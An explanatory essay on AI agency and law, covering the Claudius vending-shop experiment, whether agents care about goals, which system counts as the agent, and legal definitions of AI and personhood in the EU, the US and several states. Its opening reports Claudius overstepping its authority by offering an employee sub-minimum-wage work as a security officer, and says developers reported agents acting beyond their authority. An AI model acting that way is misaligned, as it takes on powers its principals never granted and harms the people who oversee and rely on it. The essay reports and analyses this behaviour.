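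Claudius formed a stranger sub-goal when an employee reported that people were taking things from the fridge without paying. Its first plan was to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. Then it asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee told Claudius it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway. Nobody had asked for a security officer, but preventing theft is an obvious way to protect profit.

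In 2026, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had acted beyond their authority. Such cases show that people can set a system's goal without choosing, foreseeing or wanting the steps it takes. The claim that an AI agent only does what people tell it to do is therefore misleading.

However, Fourie cautions that these incidents are not direct evidence of instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve the goal it was given. An agent might overstep its authority because doing so helps with its task, because it misunderstood what its instructions allowed, or because it was imitating what people do in similar situations. Investigators could tell these apart by changing the situation so that the step no longer helps. If Claudius had still tried to hire a guard after someone fitted the fridge with a lock that opened only on payment, protecting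 the profit would be a poor explanation for the attempt. Even confirming that an agent had an instrumental goal would not show that anything mattered to it.

### Whether an agent has to care

A critic can accept that Claudius pursued goals, including some that nobody gave it, and still object that it didn't care about any of them, just as a chess program doesn't mind losing. If agency requires caring about the outcome, pursuing a goal it didn't care about wouldn't make Claudius an agent, whether the goal came from Anthropic or from Claudius itself.

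If caring means having feelings about the outcome, requiring it would exclude many human actions. A woman with severe depression may get up, dress her children and take them to school while feeling nothing about any of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also find it conceivable that someone could act purely from duty, with no pleasure in the result. A critic can answer that the depressed woman has cared about things before and probably will again, so perhaps an agent must at least be capable of such feelings. Her case doesn't refute that weaker requirement, which would still exclude Claudius if it were incapable of feelings.

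Wanting to do something is different from merely being disposed to do it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw that was off, but not because he wanted to hear anything. Claudius's discounts look rather like this, since customers often got one just by asking.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest drawing the distinction without mentioning feelings. An agent is really attracted to an action if it is disposed to perform it because of reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, but not if the disposition comes from habit or addiction. By this test, Claudius may have wanted to find a supplier of Chocomel, but it didn't want to give discounts if it gave them only out of habit. The test works for actions that are means to a goal, but it doesn't explain what makes a basic goal attractive. A man could reason carefully about the quickest way to turn on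 every radio in town and still see no point in doing it.

We could instead define caring by its effects on behavior. People who care about an outcome tend to notice what threatens it, give up other things for it and try another way when the first one fails. In the first phase, Claudius did little of this for its profits. It did more in the second, partly because its instructions required it to check its prices. Its angry messages about restocking are weaker evidence, because a model trained on human writing could produce them as part of the role without any feeling. Claudius therefore cared about profit a little if caring is defined by these effects, but if caring requires experience, we can't tell from the shop's records whether it cared at all.

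### Which thing is the agent

"Claudius" could refer to several things. The weights are an awkward candidate because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it, and many copies can work for different people at once. While one copy was selling tungsten cubes, another could have been planning Anna and Ben's wedding tables, and it would be odd to say that a single agent was pursuing both goals. In the second phase, the same model produced both Claudius and Seymour Cash, and Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests. If the weights were the agent, a single agent was both making those requests and refusing them.

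But Claudius and Cash did make similar mistakes, which Anthropic attributes to their shared model. When an employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance, neither objected until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. A second manager with the same weights is therefore a poor check on the first, even if we count them as two agents.

The agent could also be a single run of the model on one stretch of input text. This definition fits the seating plan, which the chatbot started and finished in one conversation. It is a poor fit for the shop because no single input could hold the month's messages, so a series of agents would have run the shop, each reading the notes of the one before.

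The character lasted longer, keeping its name and job while Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with 4.0 and then 4.5. But a fictional detective can also continue when a new author takes over the series, and that doesn't make the detective an agent. The continuing character helps us recognise Claudius in both phases, but it doesn't explain what placed the orders.

The best candidate for the agent that holds the goals is the whole system, including the model in use, its instructions, its notes and its tools. The system could pursue a goal for weeks because the notes carried information from one run to the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also ascribe beliefs and desires to the whole language agent, and compare the model inside it to the cerebral cortex.

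An argument that Andy Clark and David Chalmers made in 1998 suggests that a file of notes could be part of an agent. They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. They argued that the notebook works for Otto as memory works for other people, so the address is among his beliefs even before he looks it up. Many philosophers disagree, but they don't deny that Otto is an agent, since he can do a great deal without his notebook. Claudius could still have answered a customer without its notes, but it could hardly have run a shop.

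The system's boundary is harder to draw when it works through other agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' later businesses each have a lead agent, with sub-agents for jobs such as buying stock and answering customers. At a café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. If the sub-agents have no aims apart from the business, we can reasonably count them as parts of one larger agent, much as Christian List counts a firm as an agent. The barista isn't part of it in the same way, because she has aims of her own. At Andon Labs' San Francisco store, an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them.

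## Laws that define AI systems and electronic agents

Luna could choose the staff of Andon Labs' store but couldn't be their employer, because an employer has to be a legal person. Legislators have begun to write rules for systems like Luna, and they first have to define which systems the rules cover. Their definitions, like a philosopher's, can be too broad or too narrow. A safety law that also covered spreadsheets would be too broad, while one that covered only chatbots would miss a program that rejects loan applications.

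### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The definition in Article 3(1), which has applied since February 2025, has seven elements:

1. The system is based on machines.
2. Its makers design it to work with some level of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after they release it.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
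6. The outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. They can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The European Commission approved guidelines on this definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

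The Commission reads most of the elements so broadly that they exclude very little. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so a language model with frozen weights can qualify. An objective can be one that an observer infers from the system's behaviour. Autonomy requires only some independence from people, so a system has it even if somebody must type in every input, as long as nobody dictates the output. A pocket calculator is autonomous by that standard, since the person who enters 17 × 38 doesn't tell it to display 646.

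The word "infers" therefore has to separate AI from other software. According to recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble that explains the definition, systems that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons" should not count. A system can qualify if it learned from data, or if it draws conclusions from knowledge that people encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. The Commission adds that "infers how to generate outputs" covers how developers build a system as well as what it does in use. A language model can meet this condition because training derived its weights from text, whether or not it infers anything when someone asks it for a seating plan.

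The guidelines exclude several kinds of simple software:

- programs that sort, filter or add up data by fixed instructions
- programs that only describe data, such as a chart of sales by region
- chess programs that search through moves using rules written by people
- predictions that a basic statistical rule can match, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average
- some methods that speed up or approximate established mathematical techniques

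The table applies these criteria to four systems. The Commission doesn't mention thermostats, so that row is an application of its reasoning.

| System | Some autonomy? | Infers how to generate outputs? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Yes | No, people fixed its rule | No |
| Spreadsheet without AI features | Yes, in the weak sense | No, it follows fixed instructions | No |
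| Linear regression | Yes | Yes, in a narrow way | Apparently not |
| Chatbot built on a language model | Yes | Yes, it learned from text | Yes |

The thermostat has an objective and changes its environment without supervision, so inference is the only condition that clearly excludes it. A newer thermostat that learns when a household gets up would probably still fall outside the definition if it only averaged last week's times, but it would probably fall inside if it used a neural network to find patterns in the household's habits.

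### Where the line is hard to defend

Linear regression is the most awkward case. Suppose a letting agent has records of two flats, one of 50 square metres that rents for €1,000 a month and one of 100 square metres that rents for €1,600. The line through these two points is

rent = 400 + 12 × area,

so the program predicts €1,300 for a flat of 75 square metres. Given more flats, it would choose the line that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Nobody wrote the 12 into the program, which got it from the data. Training a language model also means adjusting numbers to reduce errors, though there are billions of them and the formula is far more complicated.

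The Commission concedes that such methods can infer, but says they don't go beyond "basic data processing". It suggests that many years of use are one sign of this. But age is a poor test of what a method does, since neural networks will eventually be old too. The wording also leaves it unclear whether the exclusion covers all regression or only regression that helps with mathematical optimisation. This could matter to loan applicants, because the Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and a refusal does an applicant the same harm whether the bank used a regression or a neural network.

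The guidelines also exclude machine-learning models that approximate the behaviour of clouds within a weather forecast, although these models learn from data. They exclude the chess program even though they list "search" among the techniques that let a system infer. They do count a spam filter that learned from labelled emails as an AI system. On most philosophical accounts, the chess program is closer to being an agent than the filter is, because it compares the consequences of different actions and the filter does not.

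The Commission could respond that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, and that it has given no complete list of the systems covered or excluded. It also notes that the Act imposes no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. That makes a broad definition less burdensome, but it also weakens the case for the exclusions. Even if regression counted as AI, the Act would probably impose no requirements on a letting agent's rent calculator.

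### The electronic agent

American contract law had an even broader definition 25 years earlier. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, and nearly every state has adopted it. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing what it does.

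Almost any automated program fits this definition. The drafters' comments give the examples of a bookseller whose website takes and confirms an order, and a carmaker whose computer orders parts when its data fall within set limits, with the supplier's computer accepting the order. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody at either firm knew about it. The drafters wanted to stop anyone from getting out of a contract by arguing that no human had intended it. They wrote that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

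A thermostat arguably fits the wording of this definition too, but the Act doesn't cover it, because the Act applies only to dealings between people or organisations that have agreed to do business electronically. If a heating system ordered its own oil, the householder would want the contract to be valid, and the oil company would want to be paid. Treating the system as an electronic agent gives the right result whether or not it believes that the tank is low.

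Likewise, if Claudius, which ran the shop in Anthropic's office, had emailed real wholesalers, its order for chocolate milk could have bound the business behind it, no matter whose goals it was pursuing. The ordinary law about mistakes would still have applied, because the Act does not change it.

This breadth would be a serious fault in a law that made electronic agents pay for the damage they cause, because a customer who received the wrong book would have to sue a website. The model law avoids this by defining "person" separately, as an individual, a corporation or some other legal entity, and giving rights and duties only to persons. Its drafters called the electronic agent a tool with no "independent volition". But they also foresaw programs that might learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

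### California's rule on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026. In civil cases over harm allegedly caused by an AI, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law's definition of AI resembles the European one, including its emphasis on inferring how to generate outputs, but doesn't mention adaptation.

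The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which this defence had worked. It cites a Canadian attempt. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. He couldn't, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

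Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI did. The legislature amended it in response, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. A company can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but in practice that may be hard to separate from arguing that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, since both arguments could rely on the same facts.

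The statute defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy, but no one can use that autonomy as an excuse. A judge can therefore apply the rule without deciding whether the system was an agent in any philosophical sense.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Other states have gone further and passed laws saying that AI can't be a legal person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of these measures, counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's statute denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* gives the text of Utah's law, which forbids government bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water or astronomical objects, among other things.

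Lawmakers often oppose AI personhood because they fear companies would use it to shift blame. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, told Public Radio Tulsa in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He argued that if AI is not a person, companies can't shift blame for accidents onto it. Oklahoma's House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. But companies can be liable for what their employees do, even though employees are persons. A company can also try to escape liability for a machine without personhood by arguing that it took reasonable care. California's rule addresses the excuse of blaming the AI, which seems a more direct remedy.

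Tennessee's law excludes machines from the term "person" without excluding any human being, because it sets no test that a person must pass. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the bill originally defined "life" as well as "person", and its definition of life included the capacity for growth and reproduction. Read strictly, that definition would exclude infertile people. A court would surely have read it more generously, but the Senate removed the problem by cutting the definition. The version that became law in April 2026 states only that "person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine.

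Most law about persons works this way. Fourie explains that legal personhood is a status that lets its holder have rights and duties. Newborns and people with severe mental impairments have it, even if they can't make contracts or answer for crimes as most adults can. The European definition of an AI system doesn't threaten their status either. The guidelines count biological systems as "machine-based" if they provide computational capacity, which a brain arguably does, so they come close to including everybody. This causes no practical trouble, because the Act places its duties on "providers" and other persons, whom it defines separately.

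Legal personhood is also a poor guide to whether something can think. A corporation is a legal person, whether or not it has a mind. A dog isn't a legal person in Idaho, even if it can work out how to open a gate and then open it on purpose. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also declared embryos to be people. These laws don't make personhood depend on being able to reason or plan.

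### When a law makes a claim about minds

Some bills go beyond legal status and deny that AI systems are conscious or sentient. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) quotes an Ohio bill under which "no AI system shall be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits". A Missouri bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient". Rost objects that these bills state as certain something that science hasn't settled, and that none has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. He doesn't think current systems are strong candidates for consciousness, but he argues that a legislature that turned out to be right would only have been lucky.

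A supporter could reply that "shall be considered" only instructs courts to treat AI systems as if they weren't conscious, and that the bill makes no claim about what they are. This is a fair reading of the words, but it doesn't fit the Ohio sponsor's explanation that human beings bear God's image and that moral agency comes from this. That explanation is a view about the nature of people and machines, which legislators can't make true or false by voting.

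### Whether a legal definition is evidence

In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes counted as vegetables under import duty law, because people eat them with dinner and not as dessert. The ruling determined only what duty an importer owed, and botanists still class tomatoes as fruit.

Citing the AI Act would not help Anna much. Under EU law her chatbot infers, and recital 12 connects inference with "learning, reasoning or modelling", but a spam filter also infers in this sense. The Commission also cites a technical standard that defines inference as reasoning from premises and allows raw data as a premise, which is much looser than what most philosophers mean by reasoning. Tennessee's statute would not help Ben any more, because repealing it would not change how any chatbot there works.

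A legal definition can still be indirect evidence when it rests on expert agreement. Statutes that define death follow medical opinion, so a layperson has some reason to trust them, though the direct evidence is the doctors' findings. Experts have no comparable agreement about whether machines think. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, the personhood bills had little input from experts on AI or consciousness.

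We might learn more from which concepts courts can't do without than from any definition. List argues that firms are agents because social scientists couldn't make sense of their behaviour otherwise. If judges couldn't settle disputes about AI systems without asking what a system was trying to do, that would be some evidence that describing it in terms of goals captures a real pattern. It wouldn't be conclusive, though. Fourie reports that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez thinks the law often treats an entity as if it had intentions when it has none. So far, contract law has managed without asking this about machines, by attributing the intention to the people who program and use them.
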